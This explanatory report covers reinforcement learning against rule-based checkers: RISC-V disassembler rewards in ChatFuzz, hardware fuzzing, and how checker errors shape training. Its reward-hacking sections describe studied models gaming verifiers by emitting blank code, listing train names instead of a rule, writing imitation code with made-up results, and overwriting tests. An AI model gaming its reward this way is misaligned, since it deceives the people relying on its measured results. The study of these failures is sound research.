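# Training a language model against a rule-based checker: rewards that penalise invalid output

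## What it means to let a program score the output

Reinforcement learning against a rule-based checker fine-tunes a language model using scores that an ordinary computer program assigns to its outputs. In other methods, the scores come from people or from a second neural network trained to predict what people would prefer. The technique suits text that has to obey formal rules, and the scoring program is often an existing tool built for another purpose, such as a compiler.

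A processor reads machine code as binary numbers. On RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may build a chip for, each basic instruction is a 32-bit word. If a language model writes such words, a disassembler, a program that turns machine code back into readable text, can check each one. Given the word 00000013 (in hexadecimal), it prints "nop", short for no operation. Many other words don't encode any instruction. According to RISC-V's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the instruction set's manual, the base integer instructions take up less than an eighth of the possible 32-bit words, so a generator that picked words at random for a chip with only those instructions would produce an invalid one more than seven times in eight. The designers deliberately made the all-zero word illegal so that a processor that jumps into empty memory by mistake soon hits an error.

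The GNU disassembler checks the model's output against a table of known instructions. For each candidate, it tests whether the bits match, whether the instruction suits the chosen register width, and whether the chosen architecture includes the extension that defines it. It prints the first entry that passes. If none does, it prints the raw bits after the marker ".insn", so a script can produce a crude score by counting those markers. The score depends on the disassembler's settings, since a multiplication instruction passes if the architecture includes the multiplication extension and fails otherwise. *Beyond Random Inputs* (Rostami, Chilese and colleagues, 2024) used a RISC-V disassembler as the scorer to train ChatFuzz, a generator of processor tests.

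### Valid, correct and useful

Structured generation means producing output that must obey a formal syntax or a schema, which is a formal description of what a document must contain. Machine code is one example, and JSON, a text format programs use to exchange data, is a more common one. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled about 40,000 JSON schemas and found that the newest models of early 2025 still struggled to produce valid JSON. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes constrained decoding as the dominant remedy. While the model writes, software blocks every token (the chunk of text a model emits at one step) that would break the schema. Unlike reinforcement learning, this does not change the model itself.

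An output is valid when it satisfies the formal rules. The "nop" above is valid, and so is a program of a thousand nops, even though each one only moves the processor on to the next instruction, according to RISC-V's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1*.

To be correct, the output must also do what the prompt requested. In *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One of their example questions, about a table of Canadian football draft picks, is how many teams are from York College. A query that counted the teams for another college would be valid SQL but would not answer the question.

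Usefulness is whatever the user wanted beyond correctness. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of reward design by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), points out that a program can meet its functional requirements and still expose security flaws, or behave correctly and be inefficient or hard to understand. Correctness in this sense hardly applies to programs generated for processor testing, since nobody asked for a particular program. A valid test is useful there if it reaches parts of the chip that earlier tests missed.

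These properties get harder to check in roughly that order. Checking validity requires only the rules. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, checked Python functions with a routine from Python's standard library that tries to compile the text without running the function body. A function that always divides by zero would pass. Even so, only 56% of the functions sampled from their starting model did. Checking correctness requires something to compare against, such as a known answer or a set of tests, and the comparison can mislead. Zhong and colleagues note that a query counting names and another counting social security numbers may return the same figure when only one of them matches the question. Usefulness is often impossible to check with a program.

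### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the language model is the policy, which chooses actions. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a prompt. Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The trainer supplies a prompt, perhaps the first few instructions of a program. The model samples a continuation token by token, so the same prompt can yield a different output on each attempt. The checker scores the finished text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make outputs that scored better than expected more probable and those that scored worse less probable. Most of the work described here uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment.

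The update uses only the checker's score. It does not have to trace how a change in the model's weights would alter the disassembler's result. A disassembler works by table look-ups, so its result does not change smoothly and provides no useful gradient. Because the update doesn't need one, a tool written for quite different purposes can serve as the scorer with little modification.

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative, trains the model to copy reference outputs. Zhong and colleagues explain that this can penalise correct queries. If a query asks for people who are over 18 and male, the two conditions can come in either order and the database returns the same rows. A model trained to imitate the reference is penalised for reversing the order, whereas a score based on running the query is the same for both.

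Imitation is still useful because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's samples. A model that never wrote a valid query would get the same bad score every time, which would give it nothing to learn from. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained by imitation first, then switched to reinforcement learning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) did the same with Python in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*.

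The trainer also keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, usually from before reinforcement learning began. During training, the policy loses points as its probabilities drift from those of the copy. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Wang and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that the reward is trustworthy only for outputs fairly close to what the model wrote at the start. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this concern in *Tülu 3*, a detailed account of how they trained a family of open models. When they lowered the penalty, the policy drifted further and its average score over a broad set of tests typically fell.

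### What a checker replaces

Before programs took over much of the scoring, the best-known version of this loop was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a sample of outputs, and engineers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. During training, the policy learns from the reward model's scores because it produces outputs far too fast for people to read.

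With a checker, a program computes the score, replacing the ratings and the reward model fitted to them. The prompts, sampling, update and reference model can stay the same. Lambert and colleagues named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and describe it as the existing RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. Their function gives a fixed number of points for a correct answer and zero for anything else.

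Human preferences still influenced training indirectly after a checker replaced the reward model. PPO uses an additional network, the value model, to estimate what score to expect, and Lambert and colleagues got their best results when they started that network from a reward model trained on preference data. Adding the reward model's own scores to the checker's made the results noisier, and they advise leaving those scores out.

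*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also cites noise as the reason for choosing RLVR to train a pair of language models. A program could unambiguously check the output for every training prompt, so the training didn't need a reward model, whose errors might swamp the signal. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes further and credits the programmatic check with removing a source of reward hacking, which seems only partly right. A deterministic program gives the same output the same score every time, and it eliminates a reward model's prediction errors. But the program is still a stand-in for what the trainer wants, and somebody has to choose it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that being able to verify an outcome does not settle what to reward, or by how much.

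### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. The model does not have to intend this, because each training update makes high-scoring outputs more probable, regardless of why they scored well.

In Wang and colleagues' work, a model asked to write a program from a description could get full reward by outputting only blank spaces, because a Python compiler accepts them. In completion tasks, the model had to add very little if the fragment in the prompt already compiled. Wang and colleagues therefore counted blank output as a failure, set a minimum length, and used the KL penalty to keep the policy close to ordinary code.

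Such patches can miss subtler cases. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule separating them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer put each listed train in the right group. Several models trained with RLVR sometimes skipped the rule and listed the eastbound trains by name, which passed. To test whether the checker caused this, they trained two identical models, one with the original checker and the other with a checker that renamed the trains before testing, so that a list of names failed but a real rule still worked. Only the model trained with the original checker developed a growing gap between its score and its performance on the renamed version.

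Helff and colleagues distinguish this from cruder tampering, in which a model with access to its working environment overwrites the tests or alters the scoring code. A model that only outputs 32-bit words for a disassembler has no such access, so almost all the risk in training it comes from what the checker fails to test.

### From SQL penalties to RLVR

Penalising a model for invalid output predates the terms now used for it. In 2017 Zhong and colleagues gave their SQL generator +1 for a query that returned the right result, −1 for a valid query that returned the wrong one, and −2 for an invalid query. Korbak and colleagues later cited the penalty for invalid syntax as a precedent for their own work. Reinforcement learning modestly raised the share of right results, from 57.1% to 59.4%. Building the structure of SQL into the network, before any reinforcement learning, had already cut the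 share of invalid queries from 7.9% to 4.8%. The results therefore show that such a penalty is workable, but provide little evidence on whether it reduces invalid output.

Researchers began regularly using compilers as a source of reward around 2022. Wang and colleagues gave +1 for Python that compiled and −1 for Python that did not. The share of programs that compiled rose from 44% to 89% on average in code completion, and from 70% to 96% when the model worked from a description. These gains can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the system also included a classifier trained to pick the candidate most likely to compile. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) describes the systems that appeared alongside this one or followed it. CodeRL (2022) added a network that predicted whether a program would work, which gave the model more frequent feedback.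 RLTF (2023) used the compiler's error messages and their locations. PPOCoder, introduced in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), combined compiler feedback with measures of how closely the code's structure and meaning matched a reference solution.

Lambert and colleagues introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024. They acknowledged that the method simplified existing ones and that others had already used it for mathematics. Their contribution was to make it a stage in training a general-purpose model. Half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers. The other half were instructions with constraints that a program could verify, a task closely related to structured generation. On a test of school mathematics, the smallest model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%,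 while the 70-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 93.5%.

The method spread quickly after that. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning using rewards of this kind, and in 2026 Helff and colleagues called RLVR the dominant way to scale up reasoning in language models. *MInTRL* (2026) describes it as central to training for mathematics and code, and notes that it has been extended to agents, models that use tools over many steps and are rewarded according to whether the task succeeded. Most of this work rewards correct answers. Rewarding validity alone is an older and narrower practice, but it persists where form is a large part of the difficulty. Lu and colleagues, for example, used a fine-grained schema validator as the source of reward for JSON and reported improvements both in the JSON and in tasks that depend on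 it. No program can settle the quality of open-ended writing, so researchers have begun to break quality into explicit criteria and have a language model judge each one. This reintroduces a learned scorer, and the result depends heavily on how well it judges.

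## A worked case: a disassembler scores generated processor tests

Rostami and colleagues built ChatFuzz to find mistakes in processor designs before manufacture, because engineers can rarely repair hardware afterwards. The disassembler scored ChatFuzz's tests only during the second of three training stages. The reward is simple enough to work out by hand, but it is much harder to tell how much it contributed to the results.

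### Testing a processor by fuzzing

Fuzzing means running large numbers of random or unusual inputs through a system to expose its faults. For a processor, each input is a short machine-code program, which a simulator runs on the chip's written design. *TheHuzz* (Kande, Crump and colleagues, 2022), which presents an earlier fuzzer of that name, explains that hardware doesn't crash when something goes wrong, as software often does. The fuzzer therefore also runs each test on a golden reference model, a program that carries out instructions as the specification requires. If the two runs differ, for example in the value left in a register, the chip may have a bug. An engineer has to investigate, since some differences are harmless.

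Fuzzers also measure coverage, the share of the design that the tests have exercised. Kande and colleagues illustrate the main kinds with a memory cache that should empty when a flush command arrives while the cache is switched on. Branch coverage requires some tests in which the cache flushes and some in which it does not. Condition coverage, the measure Rostami and colleagues chose, requires every combination of the two signals, including a flush command that arrives while the cache is off. Neither kind counts bugs, and a test can exercise a faulty circuit without revealing the fault if its values happen to give the right answer.

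Simulating a chip is slow. In *GoldenFuzz* (Wu, Rostami and colleagues, 2025), a test took about 0.004 seconds on the reference model but an average of 1.36 seconds on the simulated design, roughly 340 times as long. Tests that do nothing useful therefore waste a lot of time, and older fuzzers produced many of them. *Cascade* (Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi, 2024) examined 500 tests from a fuzzer called DifuzzRTL. In the median test, only 1.7% of the randomised instructions ever ran. The average was higher, at 19.3%, because a minority of tests ran most of the way through. Most of the instructions that did run were fixed setup code.

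Illegal instructions can waste a test, since the processor may raise an exception and never reach the rest of the program. But Solt and colleagues attribute most of the waste to control flow. The fuzzer could not predict the values that determine where a branch goes, so execution left the test early. This limits how much a disassembler can help, because it can flag an illegal instruction before the simulation starts, but a jump to the wrong place is still legal code.

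Some bugs also appear only when a processor is given illegal instructions. Kande and colleagues altered the bits that determine an instruction's type and found that the Ariane processor executed some instructions it should have rejected. A fuzzer that has learned to avoid illegal instructions saves simulation time but is less likely to find such bugs.

### Three stages of training

Rostami and colleagues started with a model from the GPT-2 family, a relatively small and old design. They needed machine code in which the instructions depend on one another, as when one loads a value and the next uses it. They compiled the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and disassembled the result to find where each function began and ended. Each function's machine code became one of about 500,000 training examples. They decided against recording instructions from running programs, because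 the operating system keeps interrupting a program with unrelated work, and rarely used code might never be recorded. In this first stage, the model learned to complete fragments of the kernel's functions.

It still wrote illegal instructions, so the second stage used PPO with the RISC-V disassembler as the scorer, which Rostami and colleagues preferred to a neural network for its consistency. They drew 51,200 examples from the kernel data and used the first two to five instructions of each as a prompt, choosing the number at random. The model completed the sequence, and the disassembler's output determined the reward:

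f = N − 5 × Invalid

N is the number of instructions the model generated, and Invalid is how many of them were illegal. The 5 is the penalty weight, the number of points deducted for each invalid instruction, written λ in the rest of this report. Because N includes invalid instructions, each one lowers the score by four points overall, while each valid instruction raises it by one.

Training lasted 30 epochs, or passes over the data. If each pass used every prompt once, the disassembler scored about 1.5 million completions. Rostami and colleagues monitored the PPO loss (the quantity the algorithm minimises), the KL divergence between policies and the mean reward at each step.

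The third stage replaced the disassembler with the chip simulator. For each test, a program calculated the test's own coverage of the design, the coverage it added to that of earlier tests, and the total so far. Tests that increased coverage earned a bonus, and tests that added nothing received a negative reward. Rostami and colleagues mention no separate penalty for illegal instructions in this stage, so the reward they describe did not directly preserve what the model had learned in the second stage. Training used the same 51,200 examples for at most 15 epochs.

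### Scoring a sequence by hand

Suppose the model receives a prompt and generates the five words below. The example is made up, but the encodings are real. The disassembler has the multiplication extension enabled.

| Word | Disassembly | Effect | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00a00513 | li a0, 10 | puts 10 in register a0 | +1 |
| 00150513 | addi a0, a0, 1 | adds 1 to a0 | +1 |
| 00008067 | ret | jumps to a return address | +1 |
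| 02a50533 | mul a0, a0, a0 | squares a0 | +1 |
| 00057503 | none | none | −4 |

Here N is 5 and Invalid is 1, so the reward is 5 − 5 × 1 = 0, and the one invalid word cancels the credit for the four valid ones. If the model had written a valid instruction in the last position, the reward would have been 5. With two invalid words, it would have been −5. The original sequence would also score −5 if the settings left out the multiplication extension.

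The third word, "ret", sends the processor to whatever address a particular register holds, so the processor will probably never reach the last two words. The disassembler does not run the program, so it can't detect this problem and gives "ret" the same credit as any other valid instruction. Rostami and colleagues describe this stage as removing bad combinations of instructions, but a disassembler decodes each instruction separately and can't check whether two valid instructions make sense together.

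### Coverage and bugs

Rostami and colleagues tested ChatFuzz on two open-source processors: RocketCore, which executes instructions in order, and the more complex BOOM, which can execute them out of order. They ran each experiment for 24 hours and repeated it three times. On RocketCore, ChatFuzz reached 74.96% condition coverage after about 1,800 tests, which took 52 minutes. TheHuzz reached 67.4% with the same number of tests. They report that TheHuzz needed about 30 hours to reach 75%, which makes ChatFuzz 34.6 times as fast. They don't explain how a 24-hour experiment produced a 30-hour figure, which may come from a longer run or an extrapolation.

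The gap narrowed from 7.6 percentage points at the start to 2.4 after 199,000 tests, when ChatFuzz had covered 79.14% and TheHuzz 76.7%. On this evidence, ChatFuzz's main advantage was speed. On BOOM, ChatFuzz reached 97.02% in 49 minutes, but Rostami and colleagues give no figure for TheHuzz there, so it is hard to know how good that result is.

The speed comparison also depends on whether it counts the tests run during training. ChatFuzz's third stage trained on coverage from the simulated processor, and 15 full passes over 51,200 prompts would require 768,000 simulated tests, nearly four times as many as the longest comparison with TheHuzz. Rostami and colleagues do not say how many they ran or whether the 52 minutes include any of them. Someone who tests many versions of a design could perhaps spread the training time over all of them, but for a single design it might exceed the time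 saved.

The search for bugs on RocketCore produced 5,866 mismatches with the reference model. An automatic filter reduced these to just over 100 distinct ones, which Rostami and colleagues examined by hand. They report two new bugs. In the first, a program changed its own instructions in memory without then executing FENCE.I, the instruction that makes such changes visible to the processor. RocketCore and the reference model behaved differently as a result. Whether this is a fault in the chip is debatable, because the RISC-V specification does not guarantee that a processor will see the new instructions before it executes FENCE.I. Kande and colleagues had already listed a similar failure to detect stale instructions as a bug in Ariane.

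The second bug was in RocketCore's tracer, which records what the processor does. The tracer omitted the results of multiplications and divisions, although the processor computed them correctly. Rostami and colleagues say that this may have no security consequences of its own, but that an incomplete record can hide other bugs. They also found that the processor and the reference model handled some unusual situations differently. For example, the two reported different errors when one memory access broke two rules at once.

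Rostami and colleagues report that ChatFuzz also found every bug that TheHuzz had detected. The result is weaker if it covers only RocketCore, because only one of the 11 bugs that Kande and colleagues list was in that processor.

Higher coverage does not reliably mean finding more bugs. In *Encarsia*, Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues (2025) planted realistic bugs in three open-source RISC-V processors, ran recent fuzzers on them, and concluded that the fuzzers' coverage metrics were ineffective. In *HiFuzz*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of bugs to test a newer fuzzer. On Rocket, it achieved about eight times DifuzzRTL's coverage of control-register states but found 12 of the 30 planted bugs, compared with DifuzzRTL's 10. However, *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing* (2025) reports that greater coverage of BOOM's internal workings led to faster discovery of security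 vulnerabilities. Coverage may well be a useful guide on some processors, but ChatFuzz's coverage percentages don't measure how many bugs it would find.

### How much credit the disassembler deserves

Rostami and colleagues say that the first two stages "sensibly reduced" the number of errors, but they give no figures. The obvious figure to report was the validity rate, the share of generated instructions that the disassembler accepts, before and after the second stage. They did monitor the mean reward, but it is not an adequate substitute because it also rises with the length of the output. An output of 20 instructions with one invalid scores 15, and an output of 40 with two invalid scores 30, although one in twenty is invalid in both cases.

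The ChatFuzz paper also has no ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what difference it makes. ChatFuzz differed from TheHuzz in several ways. Its model had learned from real kernel code, whereas TheHuzz started from randomly chosen instructions. The model had also trained directly on coverage. Either difference could explain the faster start, even if the disassembler stage contributed nothing. A fair test would train two copies of the first-stage model on coverage, put only one through the disassembler stage first, and allow both the same amount of simulation. Until someone does this, the coverage gain can't be credited to the disassembler reward.

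The case for the second stage is still plausible. Rostami and colleagues argue that it keeps the simulator from processing malformed tests, and simulation is certainly the slowest part. But they did not measure the time saved. They also report results only for a penalty weight of 5, so those results are no evidence that 5 works better than 1 or 20.

*GenHuzz* (Wu, Rostami and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatFuzz with a new fuzzer that also trains a language model with PPO. On RocketChip, the design family that includes RocketCore, the condition coverage of ChatFuzz, TheHuzz and DifuzzRTL levelled off early. GenHuzz continued to improve and matched their coverage with 1% as many tests. The two projects share three authors, who knew ChatFuzz well enough to run it properly but also had an interest in showing that its successor was better. ChatFuzz also came out behind in the *GoldenFuzz* comparison,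 which covered three processors.

Wu and colleagues attribute ChatFuzz's weakness in the GenHuzz comparison to its starting from a model built for human language. In *GoldenFuzz*, they blame its use of raw binary code, because they think relationships between instructions are harder to learn from binary than from assembly, the readable form of machine code. Either explanation could be right, but the comparisons don't test them separately. They do show that ChatFuzz's disassembler stage was not enough to keep it competitive for long.

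GoldenFuzz comes closest to providing the missing ablation. In its first stage, the language model learns to write short blocks of instructions that the reference model can run without an exception. Only then does it train on coverage from the simulated chip. When Wu and colleagues removed the first stage, the language model wrote more invalid blocks, fewer of its blocks could begin a longer test, and coverage was lower. This is good evidence that teaching validity first can help. However, their check was much stricter than a disassembler's, because a block had to run as well as decode. They also trained the model by comparing better and worse blocks instead of using PPO.

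The GenHuzz paper also reports an experiment without the reward for valid instructions. Coverage rose more slowly and finished lower, and the model often wrote instructions with invalid syntax. But the experiment also removed a bonus for reaching record coverage, so either change could explain the lower coverage.

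## Choosing a checker and testing it before training

A checker can pass an output that it should fail (a false accept) or fail one that it should pass (a false reject). Both errors make the reward wrong, so it is better to look for them before training starts, when fixing one means editing a script instead of retraining a model.

### Replacing a judge with a program

Rostami and colleagues expected the disassembler's consistent verdicts to guide training more precisely than a neural scorer's uncertain ones. ChatFuzz did not test this, because they did not train a second model with a neural scorer. Other work offers some support. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in reward checkers. In one comparison on competition mathematics, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected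 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Some language-model judges also approve an answer consisting of a single colon.

A checker that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong. If a disassembler's settings let through an instruction that the chip lacks, the model gets a point whenever it writes that instruction, and training makes the instruction more common. Neural scorers also make repeatable errors of this kind. A better argument for a program than its consistency is that people can read its rules, run it on thousands of cases and correct the mistakes they find.

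People can judge qualities that these checkers do not measure, such as whether code is easy to follow or whether a JSON summary fairly represents the document. They can also judge whether a rule is right. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a model on short Python tasks and reviewed 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed a larger set. Some of these programs were wrong, but others failed because the larger set contained a bad test, and no test suite could distinguish the two cases. Under Zhang's first written criteria, 68.84% of the programs counted as wrong. This fell to 47.57% as a human adjudicator ruled on more kinds of case.

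Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample in which 62% of the pairs of questions and SQL queries had annotation errors. A sensible approach is for people to write the rule and review a sample of verdicts, while the program applies the rule to everything else.

### How checker errors affect training

Suppose a checker gives one point for an accepted output and nothing for a rejected one, and its errors fall at random. It accepts some share of the correct outputs, the true-accept rate, and some share of the incorrect ones, the false-accept rate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of training depends on the difference between the two:

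J = true-accept rate − false-accept rate

A correct output earns the true-accept rate on average and an incorrect one earns the false-accept rate, so J is the average reward for being right. A checker that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.6. Rad and colleagues derive how the probability p of an incorrect output changes during training:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

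Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive while p is between 0 and 1, so the outcome depends on the sign of J. Errors disappear if J is positive and come to dominate if it is negative. If J is zero, the policy drifts. The derivation assumes GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that compares each output with others for the same prompt. In experiments with a model that wrote Python, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicts.

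In this theory, random errors slow training but don't change where it ends. In practice, they can also lower the final score. At a J of 0.3, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the same experiments, the model finished with a score of 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 with a correct checker. They also note that with a KL penalty, which most of the training described here includes, longer training may never close the gap.

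A deterministic checker's errors, however, are systematic rather than random. They depend on what the output contains, so the policy can learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could check these sums perfectly, so they deliberately added faults to the checker and tracked both the reward and the true accuracy.

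False rejects mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and caught up. When it rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese.

False accepts did more damage, and how much depended on the text that triggered them. One faulty checker passed any answer containing "Certainly". The model began its answers with that word and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. Another faulty checker passed any answer containing "python". The model learned to write imitation code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

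Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the starting model already behaves in the rewarded way and whether that behaviour tends to go with correct answers. The checker's overall error rate predicted training results poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer had fewer false accepts at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates.

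These were artificial faults in a simple task with an all-or-nothing reward. ChatFuzz's reward counts individual instructions, so neither the equation nor the percentages apply to it directly. But the most worrying false accepts are probably still those that the starting model already produces fairly often.

### Five kinds of checker

Whether a verdict is false depends on what the reward is meant to measure. A JSON parser that accepts an object with a missing field is working correctly, but its verdict is a false accept if the reward is meant to show that another program can use the object. The table compares common checkers on that basis. The compute figures are rough and depend on the size of the output.

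| Checker | What acceptance guarantees | Does it locate errors? | Cost per call | Typical false accept | Typical false reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disassembler | Each unit matches an instruction known under the current settings | Yes, by address | Very low | An instruction that the target chip lacks | A vendor's own instruction |
| JSON parser | The text follows JSON's grammar | Usually only the first error | Very low | An object with a repeated key | Good JSON with a sentence before it |
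| Schema validator | Fields, types and stated limits match the schema | Yes, usually by field | Low | The right type with the wrong value | A harmless field that the schema forbids |
| Compiler | The program passes the language's static checks | Yes, by line, though one error can cause several messages | Moderate | A program that does the wrong thing | Good code that needs a missing library |
| Program verifier | The program meets a written specification | Often, by the step it could not prove | Moderate to very high | A program that meets a badly written specification | A correct program whose proof takes too long |

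Checkers lower in the table give stronger guarantees but depend more on something a person wrote. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five collections of such statements produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were vacuously true and others that nobody could prove. The earlier survey that Gupta and Joshi mention is therefore too optimistic when it presents checker-based training as nearly free of reward hacking on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

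Gupta and Joshi also found that the type of checker doesn't determine whether it mostly accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. Rules that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because they miss equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5. Human-written test suites mostly err by accepting incorrect programs. Tests written by language models often rejected good programs, and in one study 61.9% of such tests were defective.

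A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of checker. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on almost half of the answers. Reporting a checker's name without its settings therefore leaves out much of what determines the reward.

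### What a disassembler can check

An instruction that the disassembler accepts may still raise an exception when the processor runs it. For example, the word 00002503 decodes as "lw a0, 0(zero)", which loads a value from memory address 0. On RISC-V, the system around the processor determines which addresses a program may read, and reading a forbidden address ordinarily causes an exception. The same word can therefore run normally on one system and fail on another.

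Whether some instructions are legal also depends on the processor's privilege mode, which limits what ordinary programs may do. *VSpector* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026) discusses HFENCE.GVMA, an instruction that clears stored address translations and is legal only in two highly privileged modes. A disassembler can't check this because it has no current mode. GenHuzz handles such differences by sorting instructions into several status classes instead of just valid and invalid.

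Whether an encoding is a valid instruction can change over time and differ between chips. RISC-V divides its encodings into standard, reserved and custom ones. Reserved encodings have no meaning yet, but a future extension can give them one, and an old disassembler will then reject valid code that uses them. Custom encodings are for chip vendors, and RISC-V International's opcode map sets aside four slots for them, two of which are also set aside for a possible 128-bit instruction set. A vendor's chip may therefore run an instruction that a standard disassembler rejects. Vendors may also build what RISC-V calls non-conforming extensions, which reuse standard or reserved encodings, so a disassembler could print one instruction where the chip performs another.

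Rostami and colleagues describe their scorer only as the RISC-V disassembler and give no version or settings, so another team could follow the same method and train on different scores.

*InSPECtor* (Chesser, Quirk and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how reliable decoding tables are. The researchers tested Ghidra, a widely used tool for analysing compiled programs, which decodes instructions from a written specification of each processor family. They generated 9,725 RISC-V instructions that Ghidra's specification accepts, ran them in an emulator based on that specification, and compared the results with those from a real chip. The discrepancies fell into 937 groups, of which 373 involved exceptions. Some arose because the specification included extensions that the chip did not have. Of the 18 RISC-V bugs they identified, only two concerned decoding, and most of the others concerned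 what an instruction does after decoding.

This suggests that a trainer should check settings before looking for errors in the table, at least on RISC-V. The x86-64 specification had 16 decoding bugs, some of which made it reject valid instructions. But Chesser and colleagues built their tests from encodings that the specification accepts, which makes false rejects harder to find, so a trainer should also try words that the disassembler rejects.

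### When one error moves the boundaries

RISC-V's compressed extension adds 16-bit instructions, which a program can mix with the basic 32-bit ones. The disassembler determines each instruction's length from its two lowest bits. If both are 1, the instruction is at least 32 bits long, and otherwise it is 16. A mistake in those bits can change where the next instruction starts.

Suppose the model should write 00178793 three times. Each word decodes as "addi a5, a5, 1", which adds 1 to a register. The processor stores the lower half of each word first, so the disassembler reads this sequence of 16-bit pieces:

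8793 0017 8793 0017 8793 0017

If the model ends the first word with a 2 instead of a 3, the first piece becomes 8792, a valid 16-bit instruction that copies one register to another. The disassembler then starts a new instruction at 0017. Those bits mark a 32-bit instruction, so it joins them to the 8793 that follows and gets "auipc zero, 0x87930", which computes an address and discards it. The same thing happens with the next pair, leaving a stray 0017 at the end. The output contains none of the three intended instructions, yet the only visible fault is the leftover half, far from the mistake.

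This is a problem for any reward that counts invalid instructions or attributes errors to particular tokens. In other sequences, the decoder may return to the correct boundaries after one instruction, or a single wrong bit may produce several invalid instructions. If the model should write only 32-bit instructions, the checker can avoid this by decoding each 32-bit word separately and requiring it to be a single 32-bit instruction. If the model mixes instruction lengths, the checker needs to record the instruction boundaries as well as whether each instruction is valid.

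### Building a test set

A small set of cases with known answers will catch most mistakes in the script that runs a disassembler. The following examples are for a 64-bit chip with the multiplication extension but no vendor extensions or 16-bit instructions.

| Input | Expected verdict | Likely cause of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 00000013 (nop) | Accept | Wrong byte order or a broken script |
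| 02a50533 (mul) | Accept | Multiplication extension switched off |
| 00b5053b (addw) | Accept | Register width set to 32 bits |
| 00000000 | Reject | Script overlooks "unimp" |
| 0000000b | Reject | A vendor extension switched on |
| 00178792 | Reject | 16-bit instructions switched on |
| Half a word | Reject | Script drops incomplete words |
| Nothing at all | No reward above that of a real attempt | Empty list treated as a success |

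The all-zero word is included because the GNU disassembler, with compressed instructions enabled, prints "unimp" for each zero half-word instead of the usual ".insn". A script that counts only ".insn" markers would therefore accept illegal zeros as valid. How to score empty output also needs a deliberate decision, since ChatFuzz's formula gives it 0, which is higher than the score for a poor attempt.

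The next step is to mutate known-good cases. For machine code, the trainer can simply flip each of an instruction's 32 bits in turn. Many of the results will be valid instructions, so the trainer needs another way to find the correct verdicts. One option is to compare the results with those of a second checker, such as a disassembler from a different project or a simulator with the same extensions enabled. Disagreements don't show which checker is wrong, but they give a person a short list of cases to look up in the manual. The script should record crashes and timeouts separately, so that a failed run doesn't count as a pass or a penalty by default.

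Two checkers can share a fault. *SimFuzz* (2026) reports bugs that appeared both in a processor called XiangShan and in NEMU, its reference simulator. One pair of bugs involved the same encryption instruction, and comparing the processor with the simulator would not have exposed them. Jia and colleagues report that NEMU and a second simulator, Spike, fix certain performance counters at zero, which the specification allows. These counters never overflow, so comparing a processor with either simulator can't show whether it handles an overflow correctly.

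Jia and colleagues therefore used a language model to compare processor designs directly with the written specification. The model flagged 217 possible violations, of which people confirmed 148. These came from 73 distinct bugs, 42 of them new. A recent fuzzer found none of the new bugs in 24 hours on each processor. The same approach could help test a disassembler, although nearly a third of the model's reports were wrong and people had to check them all.

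### Fuzzing the checker

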